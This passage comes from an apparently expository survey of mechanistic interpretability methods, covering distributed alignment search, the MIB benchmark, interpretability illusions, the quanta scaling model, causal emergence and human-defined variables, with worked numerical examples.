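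The translation from neurons to the new variables must also be reversible, so that it loses no information. Rotations are reversible, but so are many non-linear maps. According to the linear representation hypothesis, researchers need only directions and the flat subspaces they span. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that this is too restrictive, and their definition also allows curved units. Sparse autoencoders meet the reversibility requirement only approximately, because in practice they never reconstruct the activations perfectly.

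The drawback of allowing more kinds of map is that researchers will more easily find one that fits. With no restriction on the map, any algorithm can provably be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can try every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a good one. Gradient descent is also used to train networks, but DAS keeps the network's weights fixed.

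1. The researcher picks a high-level variable, a layer where the network might represent it, and a number of dimensions *k* that it might occupy.
2. A rotation matrix *Q*, random at first, re-expresses the layer's activations *h* in new coordinates, *Qh*. The first *k* coordinates are the candidate unit.
3. The researcher runs the network on a base and a source input, rotates both sets of activations, and replaces the base's first *k* coordinates with the source's.
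4. The inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network continues from there to an output.
5. The high-level model supplies the output that a swap of the variable should produce. Gradient descent adjusts *Q* to bring the network's output closer to it, over many pairs of inputs.
6. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the two-neuron network, the right axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones. The new coordinates are (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2, which equals √2*s*, and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2, which equals √2*z*. The base has coordinates of about (4.24, 5.66), and the source has about (8.49, 2.83). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (8.49, 5.66). Rotating back gives *h* = (10, 2) and an output of 16, as the high-level model predicts.

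One successful swap doesn't identify the direction. An axis at about 52 degrees to the *h*₁ axis also gives 16 on this pair. A second source input, (2, 3, 0), distinguishes it from the 45-degree axis. The *s* of this input is 5, so the output after a swap should be 14. The 45-degree axis gives exactly 14, but the 52-degree axis gives about 14.6. Researchers therefore have to train and test on varied pairs.

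Another choice is *k*, the number of dimensions to swap. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separate rotations for different values of *k* and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which avoids this manual search by learning *k* along with the rotation.

However, a person has to propose the high-level model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method, in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations. If nobody thinks of the algorithm the network uses, DAS won't reveal it.

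Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% IIA on two tasks. In the first, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to detect whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS located two variables, each representing whether the objects in one pair matched. In the second, a language model had to determine whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by a single word. DAS located a variable for whether the word in the first sentence implied its replacement, as "dog" implies "mammal".

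The two perfect scores meant different things. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined the second variable, they could split it into separate representations of the two words. The network had stored the words side by side at that point, and swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them. They could not split the equality variables like this. So a perfect score shows that a unit can play the role of a variable in the swaps, but the network may not yet have computed that variable there.

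### The MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to compare kinds of unit. They tested four open-weight models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model on every task. For each task, they wrote a high-level model and measured how well different methods found its variables in the network.

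Two of the tasks are multiple-choice, one with simple questions about an object's colour and one with school science questions (ARC Easy). The hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. The inputs are designed to separate these two variables. Suppose the choices in the base are labelled A to D, and the right answer in the source is the second of four choices labelled Q, R, S and T. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer R.

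For two-digit addition, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In RAVEL, a task about cities, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to a question about the language. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The variables are the identity and position of the repeated name.

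The methods differ in the units they use. DAS uses the high-level model to learn directions. Three others start from neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders, and a mask trained on interventions selects which units to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The scores for Llama-3.1 8B are percentages of successful swaps, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

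| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Science questions: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
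| Addition: carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues expected this because DAS is the only method that fits its directions to the high-level variable. They still take its lead over neurons as evidence that directions across several neurons are generally better units.

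Sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons on average for all eight variables, in both Llama and Gemma. When only the best layer counts, they beat neurons on three variables in Gemma, each time by one point. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same procedure selected the neurons and the features. But it tests whether the features match variables that researchers already chose. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to find variables that nobody has thought of, and MIB doesn't measure that.

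In the city task, a method that changed nothing would get about half of the answers right, because half of the questions concern an attribute other than the one swapped. The score of 58 for the country variable is only a little better than that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues removed every example that the model answered wrongly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. To explain why a chatbot refuses harmless questions, a researcher would need a high-level model that predicts the mistaken refusals too.

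The addition results show how hard it is to falsify a hypothesis about units. For Gemma, every method scored at chance. The model may not carry a one at all, or it may represent the carry in a non-linear way that none of the methods could detect. The researchers also tested only two token positions, so the carry may be represented at another. A low score suggests that at least one of the algorithm, the location and the kind of unit is wrong, but it takes further experiments to determine which.

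### The dispute over misleading patches

High scores can also mislead. DAS looks for a direction that changes the output in the desired way, and researchers then test whether it does so on new inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

A component might have two activations, *c* and *d*. The value of *c* differs between inputs, but no later part of the network reads it. Later parts do read *d*, but *d* is zero on every ordinary input. If the base activations are (0, 0) and the source activations are (4, 0), swapping *c* alone doesn't change the output because nothing reads it, and swapping *d* alone doesn't because both values are zero. But swapping the value along the diagonal between the two axes changes the base activations to (2, 2). The output then changes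 because the difference in *c* has moved *d* to a value it never normally takes.

Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let **v**_c and **v**_d be unit vectors along them, at right angles to each other, and let **v** = (**v**_c + **v**_d)/√2. If the dormant direction has the same value on both inputs, patching from source *A* into base *B* along **v** gives

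*h*′ = *h*_B + ½[**v**_c · (*h*_A − *h*_B)](**v**_c + **v**_d).

The bracket depends only on the disconnected direction, but the patch also moves the activations along the dormant one.

They expect this to be common in MLP blocks, where many directions in the hidden activations have no effect on the block's output. In the task with Mary and John, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but earlier work on the circuit had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also used that circuit to find a direction that does carry the positions, and confirmed its role with experiments that went beyond measuring its effect on the output. They consider patches in the residual stream less likely to mislead.

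A similar problem arises with factual recall. Other researchers had noticed that a small edit to a layer's weights can change a fact that a model states, even when the layer doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway.

These results could also mean that the layer contains two directions that both carry the variable, but whose effects normally cancel, so that the layer as a whole seems inactive. A patch would reveal the effect of one direction by changing it without the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible, but they find it implausible because such pairs would have to exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along.

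Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can satisfy it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

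The two-neuron network gives some support to the first of these arguments. With the base input (1, 2, 4) and the source input (2, 3, 0), the activations are (7, −1) and (5, 5), and the output is 10 both times. Swapping *s* gives (9, 1) and an output of 14, as the high-level model predicts. On this pair, the swap looks just like the illusion, because the activations differ only along a disconnected direction, which the output ignores, and the patch moves them along a direction that had the same value on both inputs. But the network does use *s*, and its effect is hidden only because *s* rises by 2 while *z* falls by 4, and the two changes cancel in the output.

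Other inputs resolve this case. With the source (5, 1, 2), the changes no longer cancel, so the output differs. In the component with *c* and *d*, no ordinary input changes *d*. A researcher therefore needs to know how a component behaves over a wide range of ordinary inputs, as well as what patching it does. Makelov and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the names task, which makes their example stronger than the general definition.

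Researchers have kept using DAS. In MIB, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues applied it mainly to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues thought the risk was lower, and to attention heads that earlier work had linked to the names task. But MIB scores whether outputs match, so a good score can't by itself rule out a dormant pathway.

A patch can create activations that the network would never produce. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note that a common argument for interchange interventions is that they only set components to values those components take on some input. This is true when a researcher replaces a whole component, but when the researcher replaces only part of a vector, the combination may not occur in any real run, even though each part does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem. Its version of DAS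 allows any learnable, invertible map and sets aside a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

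## The search for natural units between neurons and behaviour

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a set of units, but they have to propose the set first. On the mesoscale view, explanations should use the network's natural units, and researchers need better instruments if current ones can't detect those units.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use "mesoscale" for an account of a network in terms of the internal modules that together produce its performance. They hope such an account could work like statistical physics, which connects the motion of molecules to the temperature and pressure of a gas. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman has defended middle-scale variables for ordinary materials. How a steel beam bends depends heavily on grains and voids much bigger than atoms and much smaller than the beam, so a theory that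 mentions only atoms and beams leaves out important structure.

### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. They reason that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that regularities allow a shorter description of the data. One equation and a starting position can reproduce a long record of a pendulum's movements, while random noise has no such summary. They conclude that a network that generalises must have internal structure that corresponds to what it learned, and they call the ideal explanation in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation". They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover.

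If there is such a target, an explanation can miss it even when it predicts every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the network's activations. A network's activations could match only one of the two algorithms for 2*a* + 2*b* + *z* in the previous section.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the target is real by borrowing the No Miracles argument from the philosophy of science. If a theory keeps making accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth, so it is probably close to the truth and the things it refers to probably exist. They apply this first to networks, whose success on new data suggests that their representations correspond to things in the world, and then to researchers' explanations of networks. An explanation that predicts the activations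 layer by layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique. Their argument supports realism better than it supports uniqueness. A network's success is a reason to think that it has some structure, but several ways of dividing that structure might predict the activations equally well. For every network, the full record of its calculation on a given input is one explanation that does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this explanation themselves, but they don't consider it a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

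Choosing the units therefore requires some criterion besides a match with the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be short and understandable, and they accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The network could still have real structure, but these points make it harder to claim that the structure alone determines which units an explanation should use.

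The natural units might also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "alien concepts" as those a network relies on but no explanation could make comprehensible to people. They conjecture that few or none are important, but leave the arguments for and against to later work. They also acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. An accurate account of such a network's internals might reveal no general algorithm.

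### Decomposition, sparsity and recurrence

Michaud and colleagues would be more optimistic about understanding large models if two assumptions held. The first is that a model decomposes into parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. The second is that similar parts recur in models of different sizes.

The first assumption matters because it would allow short explanations even if the list of parts were long. Suppose a chatbot has a million parts and uses 20 of them on a typical token. An explanation of one refusal could then mention only 20 parts, whereas an explanation in terms of neurons might need to include thousands of small contributions.

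Finding the same feature in different networks is evidence that researchers have discovered it rather than invented it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, observes that many features appear consistently across different vision models. The best-known are Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. A feature that appears in separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But a method for finding features could distort the results in the same way for every network, so the evidence is stronger when different methods agree.

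Induction heads nearly meet that standard. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what followed its earlier occurrence. Researchers can look inside a model to examine what these heads attend to and copy. According to Olah, the heads can also cause a visible bump during training in the curve of the model's loss, the average penalty for its prediction errors. The bump is a different kind of evidence because it appears in a measure of the model's overall performance.

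Olah expects still larger structures and describes several found in vision models. Features often form families whose members differ in one respect, such as angle, size or colour, and the connections between them follow the same pattern. When a network has separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. A smaller experiment showed signs of this organisation in a network without branches. Olah also mentions neurons in language models that respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would form a family that varies by both token and language.

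Most of these examples come from vision models. Olah attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. He expects superposition to hide larger structures, because keeping related features far apart reduces interference between them. He calls the ideas in the essay extremely speculative.

Olah also argues against starting from the behaviour and looking for units that fit it. Suppose a vision model has a dog-head detector in one layer. The layer before it may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A probe trained on that earlier layer will appear to find a dog-head detector, although the network has not yet combined the parts into one. Olah therefore prefers to begin with small circuits, about which researchers can establish exact claims, and build larger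 units from them.

### The quanta model

Michaud and colleagues propose dividing networks into quanta, indivisible modules that each retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. They hypothesise that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, that well-trained networks acquire the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed for prediction follow a power law. Together, these assumptions would explain why networks' average loss falls smoothly as a power of their size, even though particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly.

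Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that a randomly chosen token needs quantum *k*. The model assumes that each token needs just one quantum and that

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1), the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all *k*, makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the average loss be *a* on tokens whose quantum the network has learned and *b* on the others, with *b* larger than *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta has the expected loss

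*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* > *n*).

For large *n*, an integral approximates the sum, and integrating *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity gives *n*^−α / α. So

*L*(*n*) ≈ *L*∞ + *C* *n*^−α,

with *L*∞ = *a* and *C* = (*b* − *a*) / (α ζ(α+1)). If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls with size at the same rate α. Each quantum arrives all at once, but the average over many of them is smooth.

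The excess loss falls more slowly with the amount of training data than with network size. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. In *D* examples, quantum *k* appears about *D* *p*ₖ times, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which *D* *p*ₖ equals τ. This makes *n* proportional to (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task made up of 500 small problems. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects a problem, and each problem is to determine whether a particular set of three task bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The problems appear with power-law frequencies, with α = 0.4. Networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons learned the problems roughly in order of frequency.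 The loss on a single problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly, approximately as the theory predicts.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure, because the researchers built the separate problems and their frequencies into the data.

### Looking for quanta in language models

The evidence from real text is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. Average loss followed a power law in model size with α = 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest didn't fit the curve. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, as it should if a single quantum was responsible, but on most it fell at several sizes.

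Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. Most tokens would have to be polygenic, which contradicts the assumption behind the simple derivation. They mention other possibilities, including that there is no underlying discreteness and that larger networks learn different things rather than more things. Some of the sharp drops could be noise, since each network size had only one training run.

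They then tried to find quanta inside the smallest model, pythia-70m, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They selected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the model's weights. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used these angles to sort the tokens into clusters, because two predictions that use the same module should have similar gradients.

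With 400 clusters, many made sense, though not all. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for a shared reason. In one cluster, the predicted tokens were many different numbers, but the predictions all relied on the skill of continuing a numerical sequence. A researcher comparing only outputs wouldn't have grouped them.

The method assumes that each token uses one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues say is probably unrealistic. It also finds examples of a skill without showing how the network performs it. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

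The cluster sizes offered a rough test of the theory. If α is 0.083, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result agrees with the prediction only because the measurement is so imprecise. Some of the curves didn't look like clean power laws, and a toy version of the clustering process could produce similar curves when the noise was high.

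### Power laws without discrete parts

Michaud and colleagues cite several other theories that predict loss will fall as a power law. Sharma and Kaplan derive the rate from the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. On their theory, a network approximates a function over this surface, and additional weights reduce the error more slowly when the surface has more dimensions. Bahri and colleagues extend this account to the amount of training data. Bordelon and colleagues divide a network's error among mathematical patterns called eigenmodes, whereas the quanta model divides it among skills. In Hutter's theory, which is the closest to the quanta model, a network learns any feature that occurs at least once in the training data.

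Only some of these theories require discrete parts, so the power law by itself is weak evidence for quanta. The quanta model can also explain gradual improvement on individual tokens, which should otherwise count against quanta, by attributing it to many quanta learned at different model sizes. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

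Nobody has given a criterion for correctly dividing a network's skills into quanta. In 2026, Michaud acknowledged that without such a criterion, his scaling model isn't falsifiable. For example, if addition is one skill, its loss curve should have a single drop, but if the curve has three, a defender of the model can say that addition consists of three skills. To test the model, researchers would need to identify the quanta from the network's internals alone and then predict where the drops will occur.

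### The cost of finding rare parts

Even if the quanta model is correct, most parts would be difficult to observe. Suppose that α is 0.076, the rate at which Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' loss falls with their size. Then ζ(1.076) is about 13.7, and the expected number of times that part *k* appears in *D* tokens is *D* / (13.7 *k*^1.076). If an investigator needs to see a part ten times to study it, the rarest part within reach is

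*k* ≈ (*D* / 137)^(1/1.076).

| Tokens examined | Parts expected at least ten times | Share of all uses that these parts cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 3,900 | 49% |
| 100 million | about 280,000 | 63% |
| 10 billion | about 20 million | 73% |

An investigator with 100 million tokens can study about 72 times as many parts as one with a million, but these parts still leave 37% of the model's predictions unexplained. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and the figures are based on the assumption that each token uses one part. If tokens typically use several, each part will appear more often, but separating their effects will be harder. The investigator must also be able to tell which part each token uses, and for this Michaud and colleagues needed a gradient over all the weights for every token.

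An investigator can find rarely used parts with less data and computing power by choosing the inputs. For example, parts involved in refusing dangerous requests may rarely be active on ordinary text but often be active on a collection of dangerous requests. This works only when the investigator already suspects what the rare behaviour is. When the behaviour is unexpected, limits on data and computing power determine which parts the investigator finds first, even if they don't affect which parts exist.

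### Causal emergence

Other researchers try to find the right scale by measurement instead of assuming that parts are discrete. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed that grouping detailed states into larger ones can strengthen the causal relations in a system, an effect they call causal emergence. They measure this strength with effective information, the number of bits that a system's next state carries about its current state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every state equally likely.

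Take a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. No randomness comes from the system, so the effective information is just the uncertainty about the next state:

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state *A*, and calling the remaining state *B*, gives a two-state description in which each state leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each state half of the time, the next state is equally likely to be *A* or *B*, and the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the two-state description has more causal power than the four-state one. It also fits proportionality better, because it leaves out differences that have no effect.

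If the same held for neural networks, researchers could search for the grouping of activations with the highest effective information and call those groups the network's natural units. This choice of units wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about what the network computes.

Critics object that the gain comes from a change in the experiment. The experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time in the four-state description, but half of the time in the two-state description. If the experimenter keeps the four states but sets state 4 half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the next state is 1 or 4 with equal probability, and the four-state description also gives 1 bit. If the experimenter instead uses the two-state description and sets *A* three quarters of the time, it gives 0.81 bits. When the distribution of interventions is the same at both scales, grouping states can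 preserve or lose information, but can't add any.

Hoel has answered by comparing a change of scale to the choice of a code for sending messages. A good code uses more of a communication channel's fixed capacity, and he argues that a good grouping likewise makes interventions use more of a system's causal capacity. This explains why the number rises, but on this account the rise still comes from choosing different interventions. The example still supports the weaker claim that, with matched interventions, grouping states 1, 2 and 3 loses no information and makes the description half as long. Grouping 3 with 4 instead would lose information, because those two states lead to different results.

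For neural networks, the choice of distribution matters a lot in practice. If every combination of activations is set equally often, most of the combinations tested will never occur when the network runs, so the best grouping might describe behaviour that nobody will see. Using the activations that occur on ordinary inputs avoids this, but then the natural units depend on which inputs count as ordinary.

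### Curves, weights and reportable concepts

More recent work has proposed several new kinds of unit. One is the feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described an example from their study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. This requires a count of the characters in the current line. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and attention heads rotate this curve against a second curve for the line width, so that the two align when the end of the line is near.

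The explanatory variable here is the position along the curve. Steering along one direction moves the activations in a straight line, which soon takes them off the curve. A sparse autoencoder can approximate the curve with many directions, each active for a range of counts. But a researcher who treated these directions as separate features would report dozens of units where the network has one quantity. Mueller and colleagues mention a simpler case, the circle of weekdays.

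Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the aim is to write it as

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₘ,

where each *P* is a list of the same length and corresponds to one mechanism. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the method in 2025. They train the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to reproduce the network's output on any input with as few of them active as possible. These demands turn the assumption that few parts matter at a time into something an algorithm can search for. They also apply to the mechanism itself, whereas a direction in activation space only records a mechanism's inputs or results.

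In early tests on small artificial networks, the method recovered many of the mechanisms that researchers already knew were there. Large models have no known answer to check the results against. Researchers must also choose how to weigh simplicity against having few active components, and a different balance could produce a different set of components.

The J-space is a candidate for a natural unit on a larger scale. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare it to the global workspace in theories of the human brain, a small set of representations that a person can report and use for deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that comes to mind with the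 unnoticed adjustments that control posture.

The Jacobian lens is a tool built to find the J-space. A Jacobian is a table of gradients with one row for each output. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens averages the effects of activations on later outputs over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The lens therefore uses causal effects, whereas a probe needs only a correlation. Averaging over contexts should also filter out effects that depend on the wording of a single prompt, which resembles Woodward's preference for stable relationships.

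Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, reviewed the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activations within a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary followed several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions. They examined the work closely but didn't replicate it independently.

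The J-space is limited as a set of natural units because the lens selects representations by their connection to words the model could produce. It therefore fits concepts such as danger or politeness much better than the automatic processing that makes up most of the model's computation. If an alarming word made a chatbot refuse a harmless question through a pathway that the model can't put into words, that pathway would lie outside the J-space, however much it contributed to the refusal.

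## The view that variable definitions are human judgments

People who look for natural units still have to decide whether a cluster of similar predictions counts as one skill, and whether a direction deserves a label such as "politeness". On the subjectivity view, no method can make these decisions for them. Causal inference, the set of methods for working out what causes what, starts from variables that somebody has already defined. These methods can estimate how one variable affects another, but they can't supply the variables, and only a person who looks at examples can judge whether a variable means what its name suggests.

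The choice of variables also limits what a study can find. Suppose a researcher records only whether each prompt contains an alarming word and whether each reply is a refusal. If the model refuses because of the topic, the researcher can't state the right hypothesis using those variables. There are only 25 ways to draw causal arrows among three given variables without forming a loop, but 524,287 ways to divide 20 prompts into two groups, and each division defines a yes-or-no variable. Defenders of the view conclude that any study can rule out only a tiny share of the possible explanations.

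### Does obesity cause death?

The view borrows its main argument from epidemiology. Hernán argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question, although many people take it for granted. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes his and Taubman's reason, which is that an observational study of people with a body mass index (BMI) of 20 doesn't show how each of them reached it, so the outcome of "being assigned a BMI of 20" is too vague. Exercise and liposuction could bring a person to the same BMI but affect mortality differently. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that it matters whether the weight comes off the waist or the hips.

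Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats this as part of a condition called consistency. Let *A* be a treatment, *Y* the outcome, and *Y*ᵃ the outcome a person would have if *A* were set to *a*. Consistency requires that

*Y*ᵃ = *Y* for everyone who actually has *A* = *a*.

*Y*ᵃ has no definite value until someone specifies how *A* is set to *a*. For example, a man might live to 82 if he reached a BMI of 20 through exercise but to 78 if he reached it through surgery, so his lifespan "at a BMI of 20" has no single value.

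Other epidemiologists and statisticians think this demand goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that states such as obesity and high blood pressure would no longer count as causes, a claim that *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* treats as a misconception. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defines the effect of obesity as the effect of a hypothetical minimal intervention on obesity itself, regardless of how the person became obese. The paper concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. For VanderWeele (2018), a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the specified change, the state of the rest of the world and the laws of nature together determine the outcome or its probabilities. The same description of an intervention can therefore be precise enough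 for one outcome but too vague for another.

### Freedman and Snow's fieldwork

The second source is the statistician David Freedman, who thought researchers relied too much on statistical models and too little on fieldwork, which he called "shoe leather". Freedman (2009) explains in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* that the equations look precise but depend on somewhat arbitrary choices, including which variables to enter. Data and existing knowledge usually don't settle those choices. He attributed this reliance on models to "a desire to substitute intellectual capital for labor".

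His model of good practice was John Snow's investigation of cholera in London in 1854. Snow suspected that the disease spread through water, and two companies supplied the districts he studied. According to the Royal Veterinary College, he visited the homes of people who had died to find out where their water came from. He got an answer for 330 of the first 334 deaths. The Southwark and Vauxhall company had supplied 286 of the households and the Lambeth company 14. Snow also found out how many houses each company supplied, since a company with more customers would have more deaths among them even if its water were no more dangerous. His fieldwork showed that the two companies' customers were mixed together almost as if assigned at random.

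Statistical methods can still help after the fieldwork. In *Causality in the Time of Cholera*, Coleman applied modern regression techniques to Snow's evidence, which strengthened Snow's conclusion.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, because which company supplied a house is a matter of fact, whereas two people can read the same model's reply and disagree about whether it is "truthful" without either having missed anything. Snow's work is a good argument for examining data closely, but a weaker one for thinking that variables are subjective.

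### A head that makes a model truthful

Both arguments apply to the claim that a particular attention head makes a model truthful. Hernán would ask which intervention on the head the claim refers to, such as setting its output to zero or to an average. "Truthful" is just as unclear. For example, a model asked 100 questions might get 60 right and 40 wrong with the head switched off. With the head on, it might get 45 right and 10 wrong, and say it doesn't know the other 45.

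| Definition of truthfulness | Head off | Head on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 60% | 45% |
| Share of replies with no false answer | 60% | 90% |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 60% | 82% |

The head makes the model less truthful by the first definition and more truthful by the other two. Further experiments on the head can't determine which definition to use, so even a researcher with access to every weight would have to choose one. Reading the replies would at least show that the head mainly makes the model decline to answer, which isn't clear from the word "truthful".

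Defenders of the subjectivity view also point to a series of interventions whose results researchers misinterpreted. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to trace factual knowledge to particular MLP layers. The next year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results didn't predict which layers were best to edit. The dispute over misleading patches in distributed alignment search followed a similar course. Each time, somebody proposes a more precise intervention, but it doesn't necessarily measure what they intend it to. This history supports the view only in part, because further experiments, not human labelling, exposed the errors.

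### Defining a variable in words

The practice that defenders recommend has four steps.

1. Researchers describe the variable in ordinary language, as exactly as they can. "Answers the request" and "answers the request without increasing the provider's legal risk" are two different variables, even if both go by the name of helpfulness.
2. A language model judges whether each text fits the description.
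3. People label a sample of the texts, and of the changes made by any intervention, to check that the judge's labels match what the researchers meant.
4. The researchers publish the description and the labelling procedure, so that others can repeat the labelling, dispute it or refine the wording.

Defenders consider the fourth step more important than publishing code. Someone who reruns the code will get the same numbers, but may not be able to tell whether the variable behind them was sensible.

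The third step takes more care than it may seem to. If a person agrees with the judge on all of 100 randomly chosen texts, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If only one text in a hundred has the attribute, a random sample of that size will contain about one example, which is too little evidence to tell whether the judge recognises the attribute. The checkers therefore need to pick texts from both categories. Even then, agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because people and the judge could all mistake a confident tone for truthfulness.

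### Rewriting a text twice

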